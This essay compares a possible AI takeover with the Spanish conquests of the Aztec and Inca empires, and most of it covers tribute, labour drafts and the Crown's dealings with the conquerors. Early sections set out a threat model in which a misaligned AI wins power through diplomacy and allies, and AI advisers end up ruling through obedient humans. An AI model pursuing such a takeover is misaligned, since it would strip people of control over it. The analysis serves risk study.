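# Would AI inherit human institutions as the conquistadors inherited Aztec and Inca ones?

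## The comparison, and what the Spaniards took over

Between 1519 and 1521 Hernán Cortés, with several hundred Spaniards and a far larger army of native allies, overthrew the Aztec Empire in central Mexico. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in the Andes in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and by 1572 organised Inca resistance was over. The peoples of both empires already paid tribute (goods, money or work that a subject community owes its ruler) and served in labour drafts. The conquerors, known as conquistadors, redirected the tribute and labour to themselves, largely through the local rulers who had collected the tribute and raised the workers before. Here, inheriting an institution means taking control of it while it works and continuing to use its offices, records and staff for one's own ends.

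Some writers on AI risk treat the conquests as precedents for an AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and people can no longer remove them. They usually worry about a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and they use the conquistadors to show how such a system could win from a weak start. The comparison also raises the question of what the AI would do after winning. It would find ministries, tax offices, companies and courts in working order. If it treated them as the Spaniards treated Aztec and Inca institutions, much of the human world would carry on in outline, with people still doing the work and the AI taking the proceeds. If it had no reason to do that, the conquests might still be a fair guide to how an AI could take power, but a poor guide to what would happen afterward.

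### An argument about winning

The usual reference for the comparison is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), a post written for the research group AI Impacts. It argues against the belief that an AI starting in one laboratory, with little money and few machines, would need something like god-like technology before it could threaten the world. Cortés landed with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and faced an empire of several million people. Pizarro had a smaller force and faced a larger empire, that of the Inca. The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, and in several of his battles the enemy had more cannons than he did.

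Kokotajlo grants that the Europeans had better weapons but doubts that weapons are enough to explain the conquest. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and sailed home, Kokotajlo thinks they would not have taken Mexico. He guesses that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill, which the conquistadors had learned from similar encounters and their opponents had had no chance to learn. The lesson for AI is that a moderate lead in software (for piloting drones, attacking computer networks or spreading propaganda), combined with a moderate lead in cunning, might be enough.

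A few months later, Kokotajlo turned this into a general model in a five-minute talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*: "Military takeover is a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." A would-be ruler offers a better Schelling point (an option people converge on because each expects the others to) than the rivals do, and beats those rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

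Readers of the original post objected that Old World diseases accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo at first partly conceded and limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. After reading three long histories, he withdrew that limit and declared his original claims correct. Afonso is the best evidence for this verdict, since neither plague nor civil war helped him. His case is much less useful on the question of inheritance, because he wanted to hold ports and control trade and had no plan to govern the empires inland.

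The post does come close to the subject in two places. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him for a time. Pizarro did the same with the Inca emperor Atahualpa, and the Spaniards later governed through a puppet, Manco Inca, until he escaped and led a revolt. Kokotajlo compares this to a hypothetical war between two human factions, one of which has AI advisers. That faction wins, but by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers and use obedient humans to put down disobedient ones.

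These are still methods of winning, though. A captive emperor is valuable while his armies might attack, and the Spaniards killed both of the emperors they captured in the field. The parts of Aztec and Inca rule that lasted were lower down: the village dues, the labour rota and the local lord who was responsible for both. The Spaniards' reasons for keeping these are much the same whether or not Kokotajlo is right about how they won.

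### Whether loose control paid

In the comments under the talk, a reader called Pongo suspected that for about a generation a newly conquered region takes up at least as many of its conqueror's resources as it provides, because the conqueror must leave soldiers there and can't easily turn the locals into more soldiers. The reply was that the conquistadors had managed to recruit locals. Native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army, and he sent native armies against neighbouring states as soon as the Aztecs had fallen.

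According to another commenter in the Kokotajlo thread, the Spaniards left native power structures mostly intact in the years just after the conquest. They did not speak the languages at first, so they worked through local elites, and they reused the existing tribute and labour duties. In regions that the Aztecs had conquered, one empire replaced another. More direct control took a very long time to establish; the commenter dates the end of the last native rebellion in Mexico to 1933.

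Pongo was not persuaded that this was a net gain for the conqueror. A conqueror who rules through somebody else's officials has only coarse control over them, without the informal ties that make a government work. Running a state is already expensive, and coarse control raises the cost and makes it hard to get the state to do anything new. Perhaps the gains and losses roughly cancel.

The answer was mainly empirical. Spain drew so much wealth from America within a generation that prices rose noticeably in Europe, while the Spanish government spent very little there. A second argument, in another comment, was that large empires would not exist if ruling territory usually lost money. This argument is weaker than it looks, because empires that lost money were the least likely to grow large enough to be noticed. The treasure seems to answer Pongo's doubt about profit. The doubt about coarse control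 is harder to dismiss, and the details of the labour draft in Peru partly support it.

### Tribute, mita and encomienda

Central Mexico had two layers of obligation before the conquest, according to *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America* (Abad and Maurer, 2021). The Aztecs and their rivals demanded tribute in kind from local communities, and an elite within each community could require a limited amount of work from its peasants. An outside ruler could therefore deal with the native lords, whom the Spaniards called caciques, and leave individual households to them.

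The Incas ran a more centralised system. Its basic unit was the ayllu, a kin group with its own territory, and native Andean lords were called kurakas. Subjects owed the state a turn of compulsory labour called the mita, though historians often write "mit'a" for the Inca duty and "mita" for its Spanish successor. Most of this labour was done in state fields close to home. Inca mines drew workers from neighbouring provinces for shifts of about a month, which was enough because the Incas did not want much metal. In most families, men went far from home only for war.

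The Spaniards laid the encomienda over these arrangements. It gave its holder, the encomendero, the right to tribute or labour from a named native community, and in return the holder owed the community defence and religious instruction. The practice came from the medieval wars in which Christian kings took Iberia from its Muslim rulers. The Spanish Crown was the conquistadors' home power, meaning the government that conquerors answer to and that gives them legal title, reinforcements and trade. Private captains had mostly financed the expeditions themselves, and the Crown had to reward them somehow. It also wanted labour and revenue from the new lands, and it feared, rightly, that the captains would grow strong enough to defy it. The encomienda suited a government short of cash because it rewarded the conquerors with other people's tribute, at almost no cost to the treasury.

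The burden fell on healthy men between 18 and 50, and at its peak the system covered roughly a fifth of the indigenous population. Native lords and their eldest sons were exempt. At first each encomendero decided what to demand. In 1536 the Crown ruled that nobody could make native people pay more than they had paid their own authorities before the conquest. From the 1540s its officials sent teams to survey communities and set their tribute.

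Abad and Maurer write that the Spaniards introduced the encomienda relatively smoothly in Mexico and Peru, partly because it resembled the tribute and labour drafts already there. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, where the Spaniards had introduced the same grant in 1497, it quickly became slavery in all but name and ended in the destruction of the native population. The Crown had seen what happened on the islands and regulated the later grants more closely, so the institutions that the Spaniards found on the mainland may not explain the whole difference.

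Native lords had reasons to keep the system running. *The Incas Under Spanish Colonial Institutions* lists the privileges of the native nobility in Peru: freedom from tribute and forced labour, the title "don", and the right to take a case straight to the high courts, bypassing the local Spanish official. A lord's claim to office depended on having an ancestor in the Inca nobility, a principle Spanish courts repeatedly upheld. This gave the lords a stake in the colonial state, which in turn had an interest in Inca genealogy. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* recounts that in Mexico the people of Tlaxcala, who had sided with Cortés against the Aztecs, gained tribute exemptions and the right to bear arms.

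Inca record-keeping also continued under the Spaniards. Andean officials kept accounts on khipus, sets of knotted cords. In 1554 native lords from the Mantaro Valley recited from a khipu what their community had supplied to Pizarro when he arrived and to the royal captains who came after him. The text in Khipu Field Guide's *Khipu Recitation* opens with people sent to help Pizarro, among them 261 carriers loaded with maize, potatoes and quinoa.

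### One community's obligations

The Chupaychu of the Huallaga Valley, in the central Andes, held out against the Spaniards until 1542. In 1549, two Spanish inspectors came to ask what they had owed the Inca. World History Commons' *Report from the General Inspection of the Chupaychu* explains that an Andean read the answer from a khipu and a European scribe wrote it down. The Incas had assessed the Chupaychu at 4,000 households, and the reading went through their duties cord by cord, starting with a question about full-time service in Cuzco, the Inca capital. The inspectors were acting on instructions from Pedro de la Gasca, the Crown's governor. *La renta de la encomienda en la decada 1550*, a study of what encomiendas yielded in the 1550s, ranks them among the more diligent inspectors.

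Their question had a practical use. After the ruling of 1536, an encomendero could not lawfully take more than people had owed under the Inca, so a Spanish official could use an Inca account to work out the limit. On paper, at least, this limit protected the Chupaychu.

Mining broke that continuity. The Spaniards discovered silver at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, in 1545, and the mines soon needed more workers than the district could supply. Encomenderos were unwilling to send their people hundreds of miles to work in other people's mines. In 1573 the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, rebuilt the Inca labour duty to supply the missing workers. According to Abad and Maurer, his rules required each subject community to send one-seventh of its adult men for a full year, with each man working one week in three.

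In a community of 4,000 households, the Inca figure for the Chupaychu, Toledo's rule would remove about 570 men a year, assuming one adult man per household, and put about 190 of them to work in any given week. Each man would be drafted once in seven years, spend a year away, and work about 17 weeks of it. Under the Inca, a miner had served about a month in a province next to his own. This calculation does not describe what later happened to the Chupaychu, who lived far from Potosí, and Toledo's draft did not cover every province. Draftees received wages, but these barely covered subsistence, and many men left their home communities and gave up their land to escape the draft.

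This is the part of the record that supports Pongo. The Spaniards inherited working institutions along with their established practices, and changing those practices was slow and disruptive. The Spaniards could collect something like the old dues almost immediately. But getting the old institutions to supply miners over long distances took about four decades from Pizarro's arrival and a viceroy's reorganisation, and the people subject to the new demands began to run away.

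### How far Spain ruled

Some scholars, including the historian Matthew Restall and the political scientist J. C. Sharman, think "conquest" overstates what the Spaniards achieved. One reader made a version of this argument to Kokotajlo, saying that Cortés and Pizarro brought down two young and widely hated empires with the help of local allies, and that most people in those territories remained outside real Spanish control until much later. The reader added that the silver mines were terrible but involved a very small share of the population, and that the Spaniards had far less success against the Maya, who had no single empire to topple.

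Kokotajlo accepted most of the facts but still called it a conquest. He replied that what matters is how long resistance can still succeed. If after some date the invaded have no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, then the invaders have conquered them by that date, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. The same applies to AI. People need to know how long they would have to correct a mistake, and it would be little comfort that the AI still had limited control over daily life when the time ran out.

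That seems right as a definition of takeover, and the historians' point still holds as a description of what follows one. Rule through native lords looks like thin control from the outside. The Spaniards were too few to collect tribute house by house, so they left the collecting to people who already knew the houses, and they accepted the limits that came with it. The objection therefore supports the claim that they inherited institutions, but lowers the estimate of how much they could do with them. It also distinguishes the date when the Aztecs or Incas lost their last good chance to drive the Spaniards out from the much later date when the Spaniards could have managed without native lords.

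### Three conditions

The Spaniards kept so much in large part because they needed the people's work. Columbus wrote that the natives of Hispaniola "were and are its very wealth", because they grew the food and dug the gold. On the mainland the alternatives were poor. In the early seventeenth century an enslaved African man cost a mine owner three to five years of a worker's wages, and in the Peruvian highlands enslaved Africans died in the mines at much higher rates than native workers. A conqueror in that position has a strong motive to keep the population in place, along with whatever organises its labour. An AI with enough robots might lack that motive because it might not need human labour.

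The conquistadors also answered to the Crown in Spain, which gave them legal title to the tribute they had seized, limited what an encomendero could demand, and ran the courts that confirmed native lords in office. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés and Pizarro may have gotten their first audiences because they claimed to speak for a large state. So some of what looks like the conquistadors' choice to preserve institutions was Crown policy, and the Crown had its own reasons for wanting a stable, taxable population. A misaligned AI may not answer to any government.

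Finally, whoever seized the institutions could command them. Abad and Maurer describe the Inca state as centrally planned and extremely hierarchical, and its lords kept raising labour when Spaniards gave the orders. In places such as the gold districts of New Granada (roughly today's Colombia), native people resisted Spanish rule so hard that the mine owners had no local labour to command and used slaves. Many modern institutions spread authority across courts, legislatures, auditors and elections, partly so that someone who captures one office can't count on the rest to obey.

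In the core of Mexico and Peru, all three conditions held at the start: the need for labour, the home power, and institutions that would obey a new master. The early stages of those two conquests therefore cannot show which condition mattered most. That requires looking at what happened when a condition weakened, and at conquests elsewhere that lacked one from the outset.

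## Mexico: what happened when the tribute payers died

Central Mexico is a good place to test how much the conquerors' need for labour mattered. The Spaniards kept Aztec tribute going because millions of people were there to pay it. Within a century of the fall of the Aztec capital in 1521, most of the native population was gone, mainly because of disease. If conquerors keep institutions for the work and goods they provide, the arrangements of the 1520s should have broken down as the workers disappeared. They did in part, as the Crown gradually replaced the encomenderos with its own salaried officials, but those officials went on collecting tribute from the survivors.

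### How far the population fell

Estimates of the population just before the conquest run from 4.5 million to 25.2 million, as Lovell recounts in *Columbus and COVID-19* (2020). The high figure comes from Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah, a biologist and a historian at Berkeley. Their series for central Mexico, in millions, is:

| 1518 | 1532 | 1548 | 1568 | 1580 | 1595 | 1605 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
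| 25.2 | 16.8 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Sánchez-Albornoz (2003), in *El debate inagotable*, describes the methods behind the estimates. Spanish officials had surveyed tribute payers town by town, with help from native lords who knew their people. Cook and Borah multiplied each count by a standard number of dependants, filled the gaps by extrapolation and adjusted the results to common dates. Their main opponent, the linguist Ángel Rosenblat, reached the low figure by relying on written accounts from chroniclers and other witnesses.

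Every step in estimating population from tribute payers can introduce error. The historian Robert McCaa found extended households in the native registers, quite unlike European families, so the standard multiplier may be too high or too low. Another critic, Rudolph Zambardino, objected that the data are mostly indirect, incomplete and local, and preferred a starting figure of 5 to 10 million. Rosenblat's low figure covers the whole of Mexico and Cook and Borah's high one covers only central Mexico, so they disagree even more than their totals suggest. *Demographic Disaster in Mexico*, a table of rival estimates, gives the implied fall between 1519 and 1595 as 22 percent for Rosenblat, 64 to 89 percent for Zambardino, and 78 to 95 percent for Cook and Borah.

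The two camps also disagree about disease. McCaa (1995), in *Was the 16th century a demographic catastrophe for Mexico?*, criticizes Rosenblat for ignoring the evidence for the smallpox epidemic of 1520. At the other extreme, *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that this epidemic killed 5 to 8 million people and that the epidemics beginning in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million. These tolls are incompatible with Rosenblat's starting population, because smallpox alone would have killed everyone.

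*The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650* (Newson 1993) reports that most researchers now reject the lowest estimates. Newson concludes that the native population fell from between 10 and 25 million to about 1 million, with signs of recovery from the 1620s. That is a loss of 90 percent at the low end of her range and 96 percent at the high end, so the dispute over the starting population matters less here than the size of the gap suggests. Losses also varied by region. On Cook and Borah's figures, the native population in 1608 was about 1/26 of its 1532 level on the coast and 1/13 on the central plateau. This variation makes it possible to compare places that lost more people with places that lost fewer.

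### Why the Crown put up with the encomenderos

A government can rule a territory directly, through its own officials, or indirectly, through local rulers or private intermediaries. The encomienda had two layers of indirect rule, because the encomendero collected tribute from native lords, who collected it from households. The Crown began trying to curtail encomenderos' rights as early as 1523 but made little progress for decades. *From Conquest to Centralization* (Garfias and Sellars, 2017) explains both the delay and the eventual success with a model of a ruler bargaining with a local strongman.

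Encomenderos provided revenue and order, and in return they kept a large share of the tribute. They lived near their districts, knew the people and had armed men, so they could often stop a revolt before it spread. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who wrote a famous chronicle of the conquest, was an encomendero and took part in several campaigns against tax revolts in the south-east.

The Crown would rather have the whole tribute, but collecting it means paying for an administration, taking over the policing, and risking a fight with the encomendero it displaces. The New Laws of 1542, which limited encomenderos' powers, set off a revolt in Peru in which the rebels killed the viceroy. The encomendero decides how much to spend on guarding his district and whether to resist a royal takeover, and both decisions depend on what the district is worth to him.

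Then the population collapses. Tribute was a tax on each household, so the encomendero's income falls with the number of households. He has less reason to guard the district or fight for it, and less money to raise an army. If there are mines or good farmland nearby, he may prefer to work those instead. Revolt also becomes less likely, because the survivors have more land each and the epidemics have broken up the village institutions people used to organise. The encomendero's protection is now worth little to the Crown, and he is too weak to make trouble, so the Crown can install a corregidor, a salaried official who collects the tribute for the treasury and answers to higher officials.

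One complication for this argument is that the Crown's gain from taking over shrinks along with the encomendero's income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district pays 100 in tribute and the encomendero keeps 60. Without him, there is a 30 percent chance of a revolt that would cost 300 to put down. Taking over would bring the Crown 60 but add an expected cost of 90, so it leaves him alone. If nine-tenths of the people then die, the encomendero's share drops to 6. If the chance of revolt falls in the same proportion, to 3 percent, the expected cost is 9 and the Crown still loses by taking over. The chance has to fall below 2 percent before the Crown gains, even with no salaries to cover.

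So either revolt must become less likely faster than the tribute shrinks, or it must become cheaper to suppress, or the Crown must care about more than this year's revenue. Garfias and Sellars rely on the last of these. They argue that direct rule made the Crown less dependent on local elites and let it build a tax administration that would raise more later. That is plausible for a monarchy that expected to be in Mexico for centuries, but it makes the theory harder to test.

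### Testing it across districts

They took their evidence from Peter Gerhard's three-volume guide to colonial Mexico, which traces population and individual encomiendas by district. They recorded each district's native population around 1550, 1570, 1600 and 1645, and the share of its encomiendas that the Crown had taken over by each date. None of this depends on how many people lived in Mexico in 1519. The figures that follow are from the 2017 draft.

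Their basic design is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in districts that lost many people with the change over the same years in districts that lost fewer:

$$D_{it} = \beta \ln P_{it} + \gamma_i + \lambda_t + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $D_{it}$ is the share of encomiendas under the Crown in district $i$ at date $t$, and $P_{it}$ is the population. The term $\gamma_i$ absorbs a district's permanent features, such as altitude, and $\lambda_t$ absorbs trends common to all of Mexico. If the theory is right, $\beta$ is negative. With the full set of controls, the estimate is about −0.095. A one-standard-deviation fall in a district's population, a loss of roughly 60 percent, was associated with an 8.4-percentage-point rise in the share of encomiendas under direct Crown rule. The effect is modest, and this estimate falls just short of statistical significance at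 the usual 5 percent level. The estimate from the simpler version, with 158 districts, is significant at that level.

Two problems could distort the result. Encomenderos overworked people and took their food, so the form of rule may have affected the death rate as well as being affected by it. Sixteenth-century head counts are also inaccurate. Garfias and Sellars therefore looked for something that killed more people in some districts than in others and had nothing to do with colonial politics.

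Garfias and Sellars used the weather to predict each district's population loss, then used the predicted loss to explain direct rule. The disease behind the epidemics of 1545 and 1576 was called cocoliztli, the Nahuatl word for pestilence, and its outbreaks tended to come in wet years just after a severe drought. The proposed explanation is that drought crowded infected rodents around the remaining food and water, and rain then let them multiply and spread into fields and houses. Garfias and Sellars used tree rings, which record soil moisture year by year, to measure the change in each district's soil moisture from the worst of a drought to the first year after it. They counted only droughts that had ended one or two years before a known outbreak.

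By this method, the same fall in population raised direct rule by 29 points, more than three times the first estimate, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Garfias and Sellars suggest that errors in the population counts had pulled the first estimate toward zero. They add that cocoliztli killed an unusual number of healthy young adults, the people most likely to rebel, so deaths from it may have had more effect than other deaths. The method also assumes that the weather affected colonial rule only by killing people. A bad drought might have ruined an encomendero in other ways, and controls for each period's average dryness and variability only partly address this.

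The study's evidence that depopulation sped up direct rule is stronger than its evidence on motives. Population loss had a larger effect where natives spoke fewer languages or lived in fewer towns, and so could organise a revolt more easily. It also had a larger effect in districts with mines, where encomenderos had other ways to get rich. But most of these estimates are too imprecise to support firm conclusions, and the count of towns dates from 1786, long after the population collapsed.

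### Yucatán and the mines

In Yucatán, where the native population stayed relatively dense, the encomienda lasted well into the eighteenth century. The Crown needed settlers to hold the region, because Spanish control was shaky until the mid-1540s and most of the Maya could understand one another's dialects, which made a common revolt easier. But the peninsula had few precious metals, mostly poor soil and no convenient trade route, so a grant of tribute was about the only thing that would persuade a Spaniard to settle there.

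This fits the model well, but Yucatán differed in so many other ways that the contrast can't isolate the effect of the surviving population. The tree-ring test can't be run there, because the peninsula has no usable records. The contrast does count against the idea that the Crown was just pursuing revenue. If it had been, it should have taken over the populous districts first, but Garfias and Sellars find that it moved faster in the emptier ones.

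In later work, *Fiscal Legibility and State Development*, Garfias and Sellars (2021) argue that the Crown's growing knowledge of its districts also made encomenderos dispensable. A tax collector brings in a large sum only if the year is good and he works hard. When he brings in little, a distant ruler can't tell bad luck from idleness, so the threat of dismissal does little and the ruler does better to let him keep a generous share. But if the ruler's reports of a good year are right nine times in ten, a hard-working collector will come up short in a supposedly good year only one time in ten. The ruler can then dismiss collectors who fall short, and with that threat in place he can give collectors a smaller share and keep more of the revenue.

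In the 1550s refiners in Mexico adopted the patio process, which uses mercury to extract silver from ore. Mexico produced no mercury at scale, so the Crown could quickly impose a monopoly on its sale. The ratio of mercury used to silver produced was well known, so officials could estimate from a district's mercury purchases how much silver it was making and how its economy was doing. After refiners adopted the process, the share of encomiendas under direct rule rose by about 15 percentage points more in mining districts than elsewhere.

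Mining districts were also becoming richer, which might explain the Crown's interest in them even if information played no role. To check, Garfias and Sellars looked at cochineal, a valuable dye. Surges in its value made production more profitable but no easier for officials to observe, and the Crown did not take over cochineal districts any faster. Over the next two centuries, the Crown also placed new royal treasuries so that the walking time to the nearest one fell more in mining districts, where officials could already observe some activity and it was worthwhile to observe more.

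The earlier worry was that a conqueror who rules through other people's officials has only coarse control. In Mexico, control was coarse partly because the Crown lacked information, and the Crown could learn more. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups in eastern Congo, describes a similar change without a population collapse. The groups begin by ruling through village chiefs, who help them gain the villagers' acceptance. Over time, the groups collect more taxes themselves and replace the chiefs as judges.

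### Why the Crown allowed the most destructive grants

The Crown brought the encomienda back in each new colony for more than two centuries, and in its harshest form. This is puzzling if the Crown disliked the institution and was waiting for a chance to end it, as the account so far suggests. Early grants typically ran for three to five years. The holder could not sell his grant, and in practice nobody held him responsible for how many people were alive at the end of it, so he had a strong incentive to extract what he could while it lasted. Conquistadors kept asking for permanent grants, which would have given them a stake in their workers' survival, but the Crown kept refusing, even when they offered large payments.

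The usual explanation for the short grants is that the Crown feared creating a hereditary nobility overseas. The economists Batchelder and Sanchez (2013), in *The encomienda and the optimizing imperialist*, propose an economic one. The Crown paid to defend its colonies against other European powers, and anything valuable in the Americas made an attack more tempting. Wealth was cheaper to guard in Spain, so the Crown benefited when encomenderos quickly turned native labour into silver and other goods they could ship home, even if the work killed people. Short grants encouraged this. Once much of the population had died, there was less to defend, and the Crown could restrict the most dangerous kinds of work and take the grants back.

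On this account, the Church monitored the encomenderos for the Crown, perhaps unwittingly. The clergy received a tenth of the farm produce that encomenderos took as tribute, but nothing from labour in mines or on buildings. If a community produced goods worth 10,000 gold pieces and paid half to its encomendero, the tithe was 500 gold pieces, whereas a tithe on the whole output would have been 1,000. So priests had a financial reason, as well as moral ones, to report abuses and press for the end of the encomienda.

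The main evidence is that the same sequence of permission, regulation and withdrawal recurred in one colony after another, on very different dates. Compulsory personal service to encomenderos lasted until 1687 in Venezuela and 1789 in Chile, long after it had faded in Mexico. Batchelder and Sanchez argue that a government that had merely blundered would have learned sooner. But a weak government that rewarded conquerors' services with native labour, then restricted the conquerors when it could, would have produced much the same sequence. *Encomienda or slavery?* (Yeager 1995) counts the faster depletion of native labour as a loss of revenue to the Crown rather than a benefit. Disease also caused most of the deaths, so the terms of the grants can explain only part of the collapse.

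The bargaining account has better support, because Garfias and Sellars tested it across districts. But it leaves out a possibility that Batchelder and Sanchez identify, which is that a ruler may keep an inherited labour system running in order to use it up, if the ruler can turn the proceeds into something it values more and can hold more safely.

### Who became dispensable

The conquest had placed encomenderos between the Crown and the tribute payers, and the Crown kept them only until it could do without them. It kept the older tribute obligation after removing them. Corregidores then collected the tribute at more standard rates, from a population perhaps a tenth of its former size or less.

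The Crown did so because it still wanted what the survivors could pay. Its courts even gave them some protection. Galan's *Crown Versus Settler Colonialism in Mexico* finds in court records that royal judges restrained settlers from seizing native land. Mexico therefore shows how a ruler behaved when native labour became scarce, which can make labour valuable, but it can't show how a ruler would behave if that labour were worth nothing, as it might be to an AI with enough machines.

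In central Mexico the epidemics reduced both the tribute and the danger of revolt. Machines that replaced human workers would reduce the value of the work but leave the people as numerous as before, and perhaps angrier. On Garfias and Sellars's reasoning, a ruler in that position would not need a tribute collector but might still pay somebody to keep order, unless it could do the policing itself. The nearest Mexican case is the north-eastern frontier, around Saltillo and Nuevo León. Native people there were too few and scattered to yield much tribute, revolt remained a constant threat, and a version of the encomienda survived for a long time as a way to get Spaniards to settle and defend the region. Even there, the encomenderos took their reward in native labour.

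## Peru: the conquerors' revolt against the Crown

In Mexico the encomenderos lost their grants gradually, as the people who paid them tribute died. In Peru the Crown moved against them in 1542, while the tribute was still valuable enough to fight over. The encomenderos killed the Crown's viceroy and held the country for more than three years, then lost it to a priest the Crown had sent without an army. The episode is relevant here because the conquerors ruled for those years without obeying the Crown.

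### Cortés and the governor of Cuba

The conquest of Mexico had also begun with disobedience. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, authorised Cortés to explore and trade on the mainland, then tried to replace him before he sailed, but Cortés left anyway. In 1519 his men founded the town of Veracruz, and its council, made up of his supporters, appointed him captain and chief justice in the king's name. The town then sent Charles V a letter and a shipload of treasure and asked him to approve the appointment. In 1520 Velázquez sent a larger force to arrest Cortés, who captured its commander and recruited most of its soldiers. The king made Cortés governor in 1522.

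By then Cortés had an empire to offer, but in 1519 he had only the letter and the treasure. A captain who defied a governor on his own authority was a mutineer, and any of his men could hope for a reward for handing him over. As the king's captain, Cortés could give lawful orders and promise grants that the king might later honour. He appealed to Charles to escape the governor's authority, and Charles could accept without losing revenue because Cortés kept sending him a fifth of the treasure.

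### From the New Laws to Jaquijahuana

In 1536 the Crown allowed an encomendero to pass his grant of native communities to one heir. The New Laws of 1542 ended that right. They also took such grants away from governors, judges, treasury officials and clergy, and from anyone who had taken part in the civil wars between the Pizarros and their former partner Diego de Almagro. Few prominent Spaniards in Peru had stayed out of those wars.

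The Crown sent Blasco Núñez Vela to Lima as Peru's first viceroy, along with judges for a new high court, the Audiencia. He arrived in 1544 and refused to suspend the laws while the settlers appealed to the king. The settlers turned to Gonzalo Pizarro, the younger half-brother of Francisco, whom Almagro's followers had murdered in 1541. According to *Viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela, encomenderos and expenses for the pacification of Peru*, the viceroy spent more than 80,000 pesos of royal money on an army that never fought. The Audiencia deposed him and put him on a ship to Spain. In October Gonzalo entered Lima and took office as governor until the king ordered otherwise. The viceroy escaped and raised new troops, but Gonzalo's army defeated and killed him near Quito in January 1546. By then the rebels controlled western South America from Panama to Chile, according to *Pedro de la Gasca*.

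The Spanish court had begun to discuss the revolt in June 1545, while the viceroy was still alive. *Mediación política, redes clientelares y pacificación del reino en el Perú* (Merluzzi, 2006) describes the debate. The Duke of Alba wanted to send a soldier who could punish the rebels. Most councillors preferred a lawyer who could negotiate and so save money and Spanish lives. Distance also counted against an army, which the Crown would have had to supply from across the Atlantic.

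The Crown chose Pedro de la Gasca, a priest and lawyer on the council of the Inquisition. He could pardon everybody, spend the king's revenue and call on any Spanish province in the Americas for help. In 1547 the Crown also sent him a copy of the royal seal and forty royal decrees for loyal individuals, with the names left blank for him to fill in. He could therefore make commitments in the king's name without waiting months for an answer from Spain.

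Charles had already revoked the most hated articles in October 1545, including the ban on inheritance and the penalty for taking part in the civil wars. La Gasca sailed the next year and stopped at Panama, where the rebel fleet was anchored. Gonzalo had sent envoys to Spain to ask the king to confirm him as governor, but at Panama they joined La Gasca and helped persuade the fleet's commander to change sides. Friars then carried La Gasca's offers of pardon through Peru.

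Gonzalo was still able to beat a royalist army at Huarina in October 1547. But when he met La Gasca's forces at Jaquijahuana, near Cuzco, on 9 April 1548, most of his men deserted or surrendered with hardly any fighting. La Gasca had him executed.

### Why they wanted a title

Even after killing the viceroy, the rebels kept asking the king to appoint Gonzalo Pizarro governor. *Tentativas jurídicas de legitimación del proyecto pizarrista en Perú (1544-1548)* (Drigo, 2006) examines their letters and petitions, in which they argued as vassals whom the king had wronged. In 1529 the Crown had signed an agreement with Francisco Pizarro that let him reward his men with encomiendas. The conquerors had paid for the expedition and taken the risks, so in their view the king was now breaking a contract. They relied on an old Castilian formula, "obey but do not comply", by which subjects acknowledged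 a harmful royal order but suspended it until the king had heard their objections. Gonzalo's claim to the governorship came from Francisco, whom the Crown had allowed to name a successor and who had chosen Gonzalo to govern until Francisco's son came of age.

All these arguments depend on royal authority. The encomenderos did not own the people who paid them tribute, and the king was the direct lord of every encomienda. If they rejected the king, each would hold his district only by Gonzalo's favour, and the next strongman could give it to somebody else.

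The historian Guillermo Lohmann Villena saw these arguments as a legal pretext for disobedience, based on doctrines already out of date in Spain. Drigo thinks the rebels believed them. She points out that new Castilian laws did not cancel older ones, so a litigant could still find medieval rules in force that suited him. This disagreement makes little difference to the question of what a home power does, because even a pretext is useful only if someone whose support matters would object to open disobedience.

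The rebels did consider other sources of authority. Some of Gonzalo's closest followers wanted to crown him king of Peru, and there was talk of marrying him to an Inca princess to unite the two ruling families. Another rumoured bride was his niece Francisca, whose mother was an Inca noblewoman. La Gasca told the Council of the Indies, which advised the king on America, that this marriage would give Gonzalo no authority with either Spaniards or natives. Gonzalo's advisers also planned to offer Peru to the pope as a vassal kingdom in return for recognition, but the man carrying the proposal got no further than Quito, and two churchmen on a later mission went over to La Gasca.

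Gonzalo never openly claimed a crown. One practical reason, which Drigo takes from the historian Ana María Lorandi, is that the colony still depended on trade with Spain, and the settlers wanted to reproduce Spain in Peru rather than break away from it. Even in revolt, men who lived off Inca tribute and labour duties looked to Spain for the right to rule. The Inca throne was of little use to them because Gonzalo most needed the obedience of other Spaniards.

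### What the Crown gave up

The concessions worked by separating Gonzalo's interests from those of his followers. Suppose an encomendero's grant is worth $V$ to him and his heirs, and the revolt succeeds with probability $p$. Leaving aside the risk of execution, he can expect to keep $pV$ if he rebels and a fraction $s$ of $V$ if he submits, so he gains by rebelling when $p > s$. Under the New Laws, $s$ was low for a man with heirs and close to zero for a veteran of the civil wars, so even a doubtful revolt was worth joining. The repeal and a pardon raised $s$ to nearly 1, so rebellion made sense only for someone almost certain of winning.

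Gonzalo was in a different position, since he wanted the governorship and the king never offered it to him. Drigo suggests that he hesitated to lead the revolt at first because he suspected, largely correctly, that the settlers would drop him once the Crown repealed the laws they opposed.

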